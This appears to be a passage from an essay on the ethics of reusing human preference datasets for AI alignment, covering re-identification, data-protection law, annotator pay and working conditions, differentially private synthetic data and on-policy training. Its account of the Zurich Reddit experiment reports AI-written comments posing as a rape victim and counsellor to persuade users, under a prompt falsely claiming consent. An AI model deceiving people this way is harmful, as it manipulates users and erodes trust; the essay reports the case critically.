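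The team also put a public codebook online. It gave the class size, the subjects students were taking and the number of students of each nationality, including one Albanian and two Armenians. Without opening the dataset, Zimmer used the codebook and the team's public remarks to narrow more than 2,000 institutions to seven, then recognised Harvard from its unusual list of subjects. The team stopped distributing the dataset within weeks, and it was still offline a year later.

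Zimmer didn't try to identify any students, and he reports no harm to them. But Kaufman's defence was only roughly true. The housing records came from the college, not from Facebook. The research assistants collected whatever each of them could see by default, which may have been more than a stranger could. A single file linking a whole class's friendships, tastes and housing is also much more useful to someone prying than 1,640 separate pages.

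Metcalf and Crawford describe a more invasive study from 2016, in which researchers tried to confirm the identity of the anonymous artist Banksy. A newspaper had named a man as Banksy, and the researchers compared the locations of the artworks with his and his wife's old addresses and with places where he had probably gone to school and played football. They wrote that they respected the family's privacy and "have thus only used data in the public domain", and that an independent ethics board had reviewed the work.

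Metcalf and Crawford share SACHRP's worry about combining datasets. They add that US rules focus on risk at the point when a researcher intervenes in someone's life, but data analysts usually begin work later. A study can therefore reveal a great deal about people who don't count as its human subjects.

These cases show that researchers still need to think about ethics when data is public, but not that ordinary alignment research wrongs anyone. The Facebook team published data on almost an entire college class, and the Banksy team tried to identify one man. Training a reward model on 169,000 anonymous preference pairs does nothing similar. The critics' objection applies more to the reasoning in many ethics statements than to the studies themselves.

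Contextual integrity is hard to apply to new practices. People who voted on Reddit comments in 2015 had no norms about reward models, because hardly anyone had heard of them. Almost all new research would break a norm based on what users had in mind, while almost none would break one based on what researchers usually do. One way to make progress is to ask people what they expect.

### What people expect

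Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.2% of Twitter users didn't know that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% said researchers shouldn't be able to do so without permission. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers surveyed in July 2016, and Anthropic later found many of its annotators on the same platform. The percentages come from the 268 participants who mainly used public accounts, nearly all of them in the United States.

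The participants also rated how they would feel if researchers used their own tweets in various ways.

| Use | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| One tweet, analysed with millions of others | 21% |
| One tweet, analysed with a few dozen others | 47% |
| The person's entire Twitter history | 49% |
| A tweet along with public profile details, such as location | 55% |
| A tweet that the person had since deleted | 64% |
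| A tweet, without ever telling the person | 67% |

If a researcher had asked to use a tweet, 53% of respondents would have agreed, 14% would have refused and the rest said it would depend. So most weren't against research, but they wanted to know about it, and they minded the use of their profiles and deleted posts much more than being one of millions in a dataset. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for paid annotators, who know that somebody wants their judgements. But the survey undermines the idea that posting in public means agreeing to be studied.

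Researchers' habits don't match these wishes. *Studying Reddit* (Proferes, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 727 studies that used Reddit data. Only 101 (13.9%) mentioned ethics review, and 23 of those had used interviews or surveys, which more often require it. Most of the other 78 said they were exempt, often without making clear whether a board or the researchers themselves had decided this. Of all 727 studies, 6.1% mentioned consent, 28.5% quoted users directly, and 9.4% included identifiable usernames.

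As Proferes and colleagues point out, researchers may get approval without mentioning it, so the 13.9% figure measures only what they report. The quotations are harder to excuse, because a reader can paste one into a search engine and find the writer's account.

### Four lessons from arXiv

Pennekamp and colleagues studied people who publish on purpose but don't realise how much they are publishing. Most authors who post a paper on arXiv also upload the files that generate it. Anyone can download these files, which often contain private comments and abandoned paragraphs that don't appear in the finished paper. Three teams searched them in 2026. One found that 27% of the uploaded material was unnecessary, including offensive remarks and details of ongoing research. Another, which included Pennekamp and Lohmöller, found passwords and private keys.

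They draw four lessons:

1. *Public availability is where ethical reasoning starts.* Researchers should consider whether their use fits the context in which people shared the material, and whether they really need to look at the sensitive parts.
2. *Don't amplify.* A remark buried in millions of files is practically hidden until someone makes it searchable. Researchers should report totals instead of individual cases where they can. Pennekamp's earlier team kept its analysis code private for this reason.
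3. *Match disclosure to the finding.* A leaked password justifies a private warning, because its owner can change it. A comment such as "we fudged certain numbers" might be a joke, and nobody can tell which author wrote it, so naming the paper could damage a career on weak evidence.
4. *Allow for what nobody can undo.* arXiv rarely deletes old files. An author can cancel a password but can't take back a comment.

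Alignment researchers can easily follow these lessons because most of them want a trained model or an average over thousands of pairs, and don't need any one person's words. If they find a phone number in a prompt, they can tell the dataset's maintainers and leave the row out of the paper.

Pennekamp and colleagues also looked at 35 papers that used a well-known dataset of citations between arXiv papers. Most had no ethics section, and one argued that no new data collection had taken place. That is true, and it may be enough for a citation network. But it doesn't address the first lesson, and the same sentence appears in papers whose data is much more personal.

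### Three groups of people

According to Pennekamp and colleagues' summary of the Association of Internet Researchers' 2020 guidelines, researchers using an existing dataset should ask whether it is explicitly open for research, whether any original consent covers the new use, and whether the people in it could conceivably object. The answers differ a lot between preference datasets.

SHP was released for research, but the Reddit users in it consented only to Reddit's terms. The voters have little to object to, because their votes were meant to help other readers find good comments, and SHP contains only the resulting scores, which don't reveal how any person voted.

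The people who wrote the posts and comments have more reason to object. SHP includes communities where people ask about legal and medical problems. Many people later delete what they wrote, and Reagle's *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* found this even among users who used throwaway accounts. A dataset of copied text keeps deleted posts in circulation. Training a reward model on SHP still seems acceptable, as long as nobody quotes or republishes those posts unnecessarily.

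PRISM's participants joined a study, gave informed consent and knew that researchers wanted their opinions of chatbots. Using their ratings to study disagreement about chatbots is close to what they signed up for. They did not sign up to have their politics or mental health predicted from their conversations, even though both uses involve the same file and licence. Their consent makes PRISM the easiest of the three datasets to defend for ordinary alignment research, but it is also the easiest to misuse because it contains detailed profiles of them.

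**Chatbot users.** Arena tells visitors in its terms that it may publish their conversations. Metcalf and Crawford complain that consent in data science often amounts to terms of service that nobody has read, and a visitor who wants help with a resignation letter probably isn't thinking about a research dataset. Consent is somewhat better for WildChat, one of the sources of HelpSteer3-Preference's prompts, because its users explicitly agreed to the collection of their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. It is worse for ShareGPT, the other source, because its users published conversations through a link for other people to read, and third parties then gathered the pages into training data.

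Even if a user fully consents to the release of a chat, the other people mentioned in it have not. Users paste in emails from their boss or describe their sister's illness, but the boss and the sister never saw any terms. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the person whom data is about from the person who uploads it. Researchers are least likely to think of these third parties, who are the most likely to have a real grievance about a released chat.

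### How profiles single people out

Removing names protects people only if what remains fits many of them. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 participants and gives each one's age band (6 options), gender (3) and country of birth (75). That makes

6 × 3 × 75 = 1,350

possible combinations, or about 1.1 people for each. If the participants were spread at random over the combinations, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be

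(1 − 1/1,350)^1,499 ≈ 0.33

so about 490 people would be unique. Adding religion, with five equally common answers, makes 6,750 combinations and raises the share to 80%, or about 1,200 people.

Real participants are spread unevenly across demographic groups. In a dataset like PRISM, many participants would share the profile of a young woman born in Britain, while the only participant born in a small country would be unique by birthplace alone. The risk of being identified falls mostly on the people researchers recruited to make the sample more diverse.

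A participant whose profile is unique in the file can still be anonymous. If her country has 200,000 women in that age band, the profile fits all of them, and a snoop can't tell which one took part. The profile becomes dangerous when the snoop knows something else, for instance that a colleague from that country once mentioned rating chatbots for money. The participant's own writing can also reveal who she is if she describes her job or her town.

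The Facebook dataset carried a higher risk of re-identification than PRISM because it covered nearly everybody in the class. Once Zimmer had worked out that the college was Harvard, the only Albanian in the file was very probably the only Albanian in the year, and any classmate would know who that was. PRISM's participants are a tiny sample of a huge population, which protects them better than removing their names does.

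### Data-protection law, licences and site terms

The "already public" argument is weaker under European law than under US research rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person and has no general exception for public information. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. HH-RLHF's anonymous choices probably fall outside the law, apart from any personal details in the prompts. PRISM's coded profiles are harder to classify. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people involved.

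Where the GDPR applies, a researcher needs a legal basis, but it doesn't have to be consent. Universities often rely on their public task, and companies on their legitimate interests. The researcher must normally inform the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as it often would with a downloaded dataset. The law also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, if the researcher has suitable safeguards, such as replacing names with codes or using no more data than necessary.

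Using information about religion, ethnic origin, health, sex life or political opinions requires a further justification. One such justification is that the person has "manifestly made public" the information. A Reddit user who discusses her illness under her own name may have done so. A PRISM participant who gave his religion in a survey probably hasn't, because Kirk and colleagues published it, not him. To use his answer, a European team would need another justification, such as explicit consent or the separate provision for research. This is close to Nissenbaum's idea, since the legal test depends on who released the information as well as whether it is public.

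In the United States, privacy laws often exempt publicly available information. Hong and colleagues criticise this exemption after auditing CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's CVs. They also estimate that the curators' face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces. Preference datasets are thousands of times smaller, so people can check them much more thoroughly, but automatic filters will miss some personal details in them too.

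A dataset's licence doesn't settle whether using the data is fair. CommonPool's licence permits commercial use, although its curators say they intended the dataset for academic research. The licence also covers only the links and captions, not the images, which belong to other people. Similarly, if a prompt in a preference dataset describes the illness of the writer's sister, the dataset's licence doesn't mean that she gave permission.

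Complying with a site's terms doesn't establish that using its data is fair, either. Proferes and colleagues note that some authors cite their compliance with Reddit's terms, which at the time didn't explicitly prohibit collecting data. But individual communities on Reddit often have their own rules to protect members, and sitewide terms apply equally to a recipe and a confession. Terms also change. Reddit's data was free to collect in bulk when Proferes and colleagues wrote, but Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023.

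### Taking data back

People who object to a dataset usually find out about it too late. LAION, a group that published links to five billion captioned images, took its dataset offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. It released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, as Hong and colleagues note, companies had trained popular image generators on parts of the original. When someone found their medical records in the dataset and asked to have them removed, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

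LAION had at least published links instead of copies, so if a website deletes an image, later users of the dataset can't download it. Twitter adopted a similar rule that let researchers share the ID numbers of tweets but not the full records. Anyone who wanted the text had to fetch it again, and deleted tweets were no longer available. But Proferes and colleagues point out that two researchers who fetch the same dataset a year apart get different data and may be unable to reproduce each other's results.

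Distributing SHP as a list of comment IDs would respect deletions in this way. It wouldn't work for HH-RLHF or PRISM, whose text exists nowhere else. For those, the maintainers can only publish a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one. NeurIPS tells authors to stop using withdrawn datasets, but a researcher with a copy from three years ago may not know about the withdrawal. A developer also can't simply delete one person's judgements from a finished reward model, because those judgements have slightly affected all of its parameters. Retraining without them works, but few developers will do it for one request.

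### Can creators release less?

Since recall works so badly, the best protections are those that creators apply before release. In the example above, grouping the 75 countries into 8 regions would leave 144 combinations, with an average of about ten people in each. If people were evenly spread, almost nobody would be unique. But researchers could no longer compare neighbouring countries, which is one reason to collect such data.

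Another option is to publish the preference pairs openly and give the profiles only to people who apply. The Facebook team also restricted access, but its carelessly written codebook undid much of the benefit, so the documentation should be prepared as carefully as the data. This still looks like a sensible compromise for a dataset like PRISM. Most users want only the ratings and would lose nothing, while those who study differences between people would have to explain their plans.

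The most ambitious option is to release artificial data. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, present a method for doing this with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A procedure is differentially private if, for any set S of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

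Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. With ε at 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an output that had a 1% chance without your record could have a chance of at most about 7.4% with it, plus δ. The method works like this:

1. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the rejected response's list from the chosen one's gives the direction of the preference.
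2. The program compresses these directions to 20 numbers each and sorts them into five clusters of similar preferences, adding random noise as it does so.
3. It trains a small reward model on each cluster, again with noise.
4. For each prompt in a separate public collection, a chatbot writes five responses. The program picks one of the reward models, with larger clusters more likely to supply it, and labels the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected.

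The new pairs contain none of the original text. Gao and Yang trained Pythia 2.8B, a small model, on them and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred responses in the original datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers.

| Original dataset | Before training | Artificial pairs, ε = 2 | Real pairs with noise, ε = 2 | Real pairs, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
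| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 12.1% | 56.5% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| OpenAI's summaries | 11.6% | 68.5% | 62.0% | 64.5% |

Surprisingly, the artificial data beats the real data it imitates. Gao and Yang attribute much of this to the chatbot, which writes better responses than the original datasets contain and so gives the small model better examples to copy. They report that their method still does better than the others when every method uses the same prompts or the same chatbot. But the results depend heavily on which chatbot is used. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses and ε was 4, the artificial pairs did worse than noisy training on real pairs for two of the three other models Gao and Yang tried.

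They also tested whether an attacker could tell which OpenAssistant records had gone into a model's training. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the attack scored between 62 and 70 against models trained on real pairs with noise. It scored about 51 against models trained on artificial pairs, whether or not noise was used to make the pairs. The protection in this test therefore came from replacing the text, and the test can't show whether the noise added any protection.

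The guarantee is weaker for people who contributed many records, because it covers one record at a time and the ε values add up. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so at ε = 2 their combined ε is 134, and a limit of e^134 is too high to offer any protection. Gao and Yang also set δ to one divided by the number of records, which is loose enough that a program could publish one random record in full and still satisfy the guarantee.

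Researchers who want to know how people disagree would learn little from the artificial pairs, which don't record who preferred what. The method also can't help people whose data is already public, and all three datasets in these experiments had been public for years. It would be most useful to a company that wants to share what it has learned from customers' conversations without publishing them.

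## What is owed to the people who did the judging?

Annotators might complain about more than privacy. They also did a job, sometimes an unpleasant one, and readers can't learn from an ethics statement about public data what the job paid or what the annotators had to read. Someone who downloads the dataset later can't change those conditions, but does choose which dataset to use and what to report about it.

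### What the work paid

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour. The task took 70 minutes on average, so a typical participant earned £10.50, and all 1,500 together earned about £16,000. Zhang and colleagues report much higher rates for Community Alignment, from $28 to $90 an hour depending on the annotator's country and education.

These projects also reflect different ideas of fair pay. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour, although that buys far more in some countries than in others. In Britain, the rate was below the £10.42 minimum wage that applied to most adult employees at the time, but not to research participants. In Community Alignment, two people choosing among the same four responses could earn very different amounts.

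Other teams compare pay with local wages. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier paper from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, gives a contract estimate of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, or 2 to 2.6 times the local average. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), which had annotators compare news articles, describes its pay as fair because it was in line with Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. Annotators earned 26 cents a pair, so they had to finish one about every 14 minutes to make the minimum wage. They rated the project 4.98 out of 5 and may well have agreed that the pay was fair, but readers learn very little from the word "fair" without the figure.

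Pay for HH-RLHF is harder to work out. Bai and colleagues aimed to pay significantly more than California's minimum wage, which was $15 an hour in 2022, but Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per task. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mechanical Turk workers paid to provoke Anthropic's models got $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least two such sets an hour. Two sets an hour comes to $15 to $19. Someone who needed 40 minutes for a set at the lowest rate would have made $11.25 an hour.

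Even that calculation leaves out unpaid time. If a worker earns $7.50 in half an hour but spent 20 minutes looking for the task, she makes $9 an hour, not $15. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) covered 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. The average employer on the site paid over $11 an hour, but the low payers posted much more of the work. Anthropic's regular annotators probably earned more than the median worker in that study, since they didn't have to search for each task.

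Unpaid time is still a problem on newer platforms. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, freelancers in five countries report that training and meetings at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, are mostly unpaid. Two estimate that they really earn about $4 or $5 an hour. These are a few people's estimates, and nobody has linked them to a particular public dataset.

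| Dataset | What is known about pay |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Target well above $15 an hour; many workers paid by the task |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | $7.02–9.09 an hour, estimated in an earlier project by the same group |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | No hourly rate disclosed |
| PRISM | £9 an hour |
| Community Alignment | $28–90 an hour |
| OpenAssistant | Unpaid volunteers |
| Arena | Unpaid; visitors use the models free |
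| SHP | Unpaid; the voters weren't doing a job |

Paying crowdworkers more needn't add much to the collector's costs. Ganguli and colleagues put the crowdworkers' pay at $60,000 or more, and the full cost, including engineers and computing, at ten times that or more. Doubling the crowdworkers' pay would have raised the full cost by about a tenth at most.

### Targets and surveillance

How annotators are paid can affect the data as well as the annotators. Bai and colleagues noticed that paying Mechanical Turk workers by the task encouraged quicker conversations. These workers produced 80–85% of the comparisons from Anthropic's select group in a typical week.

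Some projects also reward agreement. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) hired eight part-time annotators at $15 an hour and raised one group's pay to $18 for beating the minimum speed with good agreement scores. Rewarding agreement makes sense if there is a right answer, but in preference data it gives people a reason to guess what everyone else will choose. A researcher who later measures disagreement would then underestimate it.

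Platforms may also watch annotators closely. In October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI under European data-protection law, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers record Outlier freelancers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, in enough detail to replay a whole session as a video. It also alleges that workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports a further allegation that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook were running too.

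Scale AI rejects the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Regulators haven't found any wrongdoing. Agreement is a weak defence if refusing means losing the work. Scale AI supplied most of the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, but the complaints aren't about that dataset, so it would be unfair to assume that its annotators worked under the same conditions.

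American disputes have been more about pay and injury. In January 2025, former contractors sued Scale AI in California, alleging that work on prompts about violence and abuse had harmed them psychologically. In May 2025, the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company's pay practices. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive, which makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status and restricts how platforms monitor them. It's too early to know how much the directive will help annotators.

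### Provoking a model for a living

Shmueli and colleagues argue that decent pay doesn't settle the ethics of crowdwork. They describe five other risks, all of which could arise in preference data:

- Psychological harm. This doesn't require extreme material. Annotators of ordinary broadcast news reported nightmares about the task in 2000, and their employer arranged activities to relieve stress.
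- Revealing sensitive information. Besides what workers write, platforms let researchers select them by traits such as financial situation or political affiliation.
- Including vulnerable people without knowing it. A researcher can't easily check that a worker is an adult, and many workers live in poorer countries.
- Losing anonymity. A Mechanical Turk worker's ID was also used elsewhere on Amazon, so searching for it could turn up the person's product reviews.
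- Encouraging compulsive work. Mechanical Turk added a dashboard of daily goals, and OpenAssistant ranked its volunteers on a leaderboard.

For most preference tasks these risks are small. Choosing the better email to a professor is unlikely to upset anyone. The risks are greater in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF because annotators had to invent the abuse. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that such workers have to simulate harmful content as well as read it, and that psychologists have done little research on how this affects them. The nearest evidence comes from content moderators. Those who review child sexual abuse material can develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress at rates comparable to emergency workers, but that material is much worse than most of what a chatbot writes.

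Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 hostile conversations from 324 people, and about 50 of those people produced 80% of the conversations. They averaged around 620 conversations each, or some 60 hours of trying to make a chatbot say something vile.

Anthropic took more care than most. It warned people what to expect, let them choose their own topics, and suggested breaks, walks and a cup of tea. A smaller group from Upwork reviewed finished conversations. These reviewers could preview and skip any conversation, earned at least $20 an hour, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. Anthropic had interviewed specialists in protecting content moderators, and the specialists recommended paying for time because quotas add stress. It followed that advice for the reviewers, but it still paid the Mechanical Turk workers by the set for writing the attacks.

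The reviewers also filled in a well-being survey. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and one wrote, "These tasks are so fun". These results are encouraging, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people, and anyone who hated the work could have left or ignored the survey. Anthropic surveyed only the reviewers, so the results don't cover the hundreds of people who wrote the attacks.

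### "The work is already done"

Downloading HH-RLHF in 2026 doesn't reduce what anyone was paid in 2022 or give anyone another nightmare, and refusing to use it wouldn't help the annotators. If a researcher needs examples of people attacking a chatbot, reusing the dataset also means nobody has to spend another 60 hours writing them. This is a good argument, and for unpleasant material it is a positive reason to reuse what exists.

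Critics can reply that reuse rewards the collector, since datasets bring their creators citations, reputation and users regardless of what the annotators earned. They can also object to benefiting from a wrong, even one the researcher reusing the data had no part in. Finally, they can argue that researchers who rely on reuse may get out of the habit of thinking about how participants are treated. Running a new study requires deciding what to pay people, what to warn them about and how they can stop, and the NeurIPS checklist asks for some of this. A researcher who downloads a dataset can answer "NA" without considering any of it.

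People in medicine have argued for decades about similar questions, over results obtained through terrible crimes. Doctors at Dachau put prisoners in freezing water to study hypothermia, and many died. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US researchers left 399 Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress. Underpaying somebody to compare chatbots is nowhere near as serious, and the medical cases are useful here only because people have had to work out exactly what would be wrong with using the results.

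The worry that citing data rewards whoever collected it depends on whether the collector is still working, as well as on how bad the wrong was. Citing the Dachau experiments today can't encourage the men who ran them. In 1966, however, the anaesthetist Henry Beecher exposed unethical studies by living American colleagues, who could still be discouraged. He argued that journals should refuse improperly obtained data, much as courts exclude illegally obtained evidence, even if medicine lost something by it. Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA are still collecting data, so the worry applies to them, though one more citation is a very small incentive. A citation also rewards them for publishing. If researchers boycotted every company dataset with an uncertain pay record, companies might keep their data private, and outsiders would know even less about the annotators.

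The objection to benefiting from a wrong is harder to define. Some surgeons still consult an anatomical atlas by Eduard Pernkopf, a Nazi professor in Vienna, whose artists probably drew some of the plates from the bodies of executed prisoners. Jewish guidance known as the Vienna Protocol permits this when it would help a patient, as long as people are told where the drawings came from. On this view, someone can benefit from a wrong without sharing the guilt, but shouldn't hide that the wrong occurred.

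A critic of a preference dataset first has to show that the annotators were wronged, and an undisclosed wage isn't evidence of a low one. If they were underpaid, deleting the dataset wouldn't compensate them. The collector or vendor knows who they are and could pay them the difference. A later user can't, and can only avoid concealing the underpayment.

The third reply is the most convincing, because it holds even if no one was wronged and answering it might take only an hour. It gives researchers a reason to ask the same questions about an old dataset that a new study would have raised, but not to avoid reusing it.

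### Would labour protection be enough?

Kaushik and colleagues regard most annotators as part of the research team, so they want employment and workplace safety rules to protect them, and would reserve ethics review for studies of the workers themselves. This seems right for someone who spends eight hours a day labelling responses. Pay, breaks and unfair dismissal are ordinary workplace problems, and a committee that approves a study once is badly placed to deal with them.

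The two systems can disagree about pay. A union worries that it is too low, while an ethics board also worries that it is too high, because a large payment might persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Shmueli and colleagues quote one university's rule that payment shouldn't be an "undue inducement to participate". A board might therefore question paying annotators $90 an hour to read violent text, although few of them would object.

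Relying on labour protection is a problem because many annotators don't have it. Platforms usually treat them as independent contractors, who in the United States have no federal right to a minimum wage. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and a campaign group, lists unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and a lack of mental health protections among their problems. Kaushik and colleagues describe the protection that annotators ought to get. Until they get it, taking them out of ethics review could leave them without either labour protection or ethical oversight.

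Even good labour law would miss some of these people. OpenAssistant's volunteers and Arena's visitors have no employer. PRISM's participants were paid, but they were also Kirk and colleagues' research subjects, so they needed ethics board review as well as a fair rate. Labour law also barely covers what happens to a dataset after the job ends, and its duties fall on employers, not on someone who downloads the file four years later.

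### What a later user can do

The first duty is to read how the data was collected. For HH-RLHF, this means reading Bai and colleagues' appendix on crowdworkers and Ganguli and colleagues' datasheet for the hostile conversations. The datasheet describes the ethics review as informal and internal, and reports that workers knew Anthropic might publish their conversations without names.

Anthropic told the reviewers that it might release aggregate statistics, but the published data also includes the topic tags that reviewers gave to individual conversations. This probably harms nobody, since the tags don't identify the reviewers, but Anthropic released a little more than it had told them it might.

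The second duty is to report what is known about pay and consent, and to admit what isn't. A paper that uses the hostile conversations could include something like this:

Anthropic paid US crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which came to at least $20 an hour. It warned them about the content and told them it might publish the transcripts without names. We do not know how much unpaid time the work involved or how it affected the people who wrote the attacks.

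Reporting what the judges were paid is more useful than writing "we used only public data", and no harder. If the pay is unknown, researchers should write "unknown", not "fair". They can also email the dataset's creators, who may have left the figure out. Shmueli and colleagues found that the share of crowdsourcing papers mentioning payment rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020, but many gave the price per task or the total cost, which doesn't show what a worker earned per hour.

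The third is to prefer well-documented data when two datasets would do equally well. Often they won't, as PRISM's short replies can't replace 39,000 attacks on a chatbot, and nobody should choose the wrong data for a safety study because its workers' pay is easier to look up. Documentation doesn't guarantee good conditions, but creators who paid badly have a reason to keep quiet about it, and they will have less reason if keeping quiet loses them users.

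Dataset creators can disclose how they treated annotators with little work. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark on how well models reflect different communities, reports in a few sentences that its three annotators earned about $15 an hour, knew that they might see sensitive material, and could skip anything without penalty. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for dataset creators, includes questions about what annotators earned and which pay standard the creators had in mind. Later users can check each step of its worked example, in which annotators earn $6.25 for 40 tweets with a 15-minute limit, or at least $25 an hour, a rate based on a living-wage calculator.

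## When should researchers collect new judgements instead?

Reusing a dataset requires nothing more from its annotators. If researchers can answer their question with the existing judgements, this is nearly reason enough to use them.

Reuse also makes results comparable. If two groups train the same starting model on HH-RLHF with different variants of DPO, differences between annotators can't explain why one result is better. If each group had hired its own annotators, it would be unclear whether the better model had a better algorithm or more careful annotators.

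Reuse also opens this research to groups that can't pay for a vendor contract, since even a small one costs some $500,000. Lambert reports that vendors also have a limited supply of workers and favour customers with large budgets or influential names. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. A team collecting data for the first time may see no improvement by the last weeks of its contract and still have to keep collecting comparisons of responses it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model, which would mean that annotators did the work, some of it unpleasant, for no result.

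### The Zurich experiment

Collecting new data can also wrong people directly. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for several months to measure how persuasive the comments were. The bots made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

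The moderators' announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used a second language model to guess each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their post history, so that they could tailor the comments to that person. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for this step, which falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

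A university ethics committee reviewed the plan for this study and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values, which the committee had considered, to personally tailored ones without consulting the committee again.

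Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers defended their study by arguing that disclosure would have made it unworkable, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that they had also apologised by late May.

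It's hard to say how badly the experiment hurt any one person, though anyone who confided in a supposed fellow survivor was deceived about something that mattered. The damage to the forum is clearer. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

The moderators contrasted the Zurich experiment with a study by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum. OpenAI still needed new judgements, because its models wrote replies to old posts and testers had to rate how persuasive those replies were. Its study was easier to defend because the testers knew what they were taking part in. The Zurich case is therefore a strong argument against experimenting on people in secret, but a much weaker one against paying volunteers to compare chatbots,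 as PRISM did.

### Do judgements of old models fit new ones?

The most common technical reason to collect new judgements is that models change. In the example of the email to the professor, an old dataset might pair a polite email with a rude one. A current model rarely writes the rude one. Its two candidates might both be polite, with one inventing a grandmother's funeral to explain the delay. A reward model trained on the old pair will still score both emails, but it has learned to prefer politeness, which doesn't help to choose between them.

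On-policy data avoids this problem because annotators judge responses from the model in training or a close relative of it. Lambert describes the superiority of such data as an important assumption behind how developers collect preferences. The reasoning is that each model writes differently, so judgements of responses from its own family are a more reliable guide. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data isn't well documented.

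Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with DPO in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained three models for two rounds each. In each round, a model learned either from existing responses in the UltraFeedback dataset ("static" below) or from responses it had just written ("own"). The scores are length-adjusted win rates against a fixed set of reference responses.

| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
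|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Static, then static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Static, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then static | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from static data (9.4 points against 3.1). Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from static data (5.6 against 12.7). But after Zephyr had trained on static data, it gained about four times as much from its own responses as from more static data. Phi-2 got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses first, although its scores barely changed in any condition.

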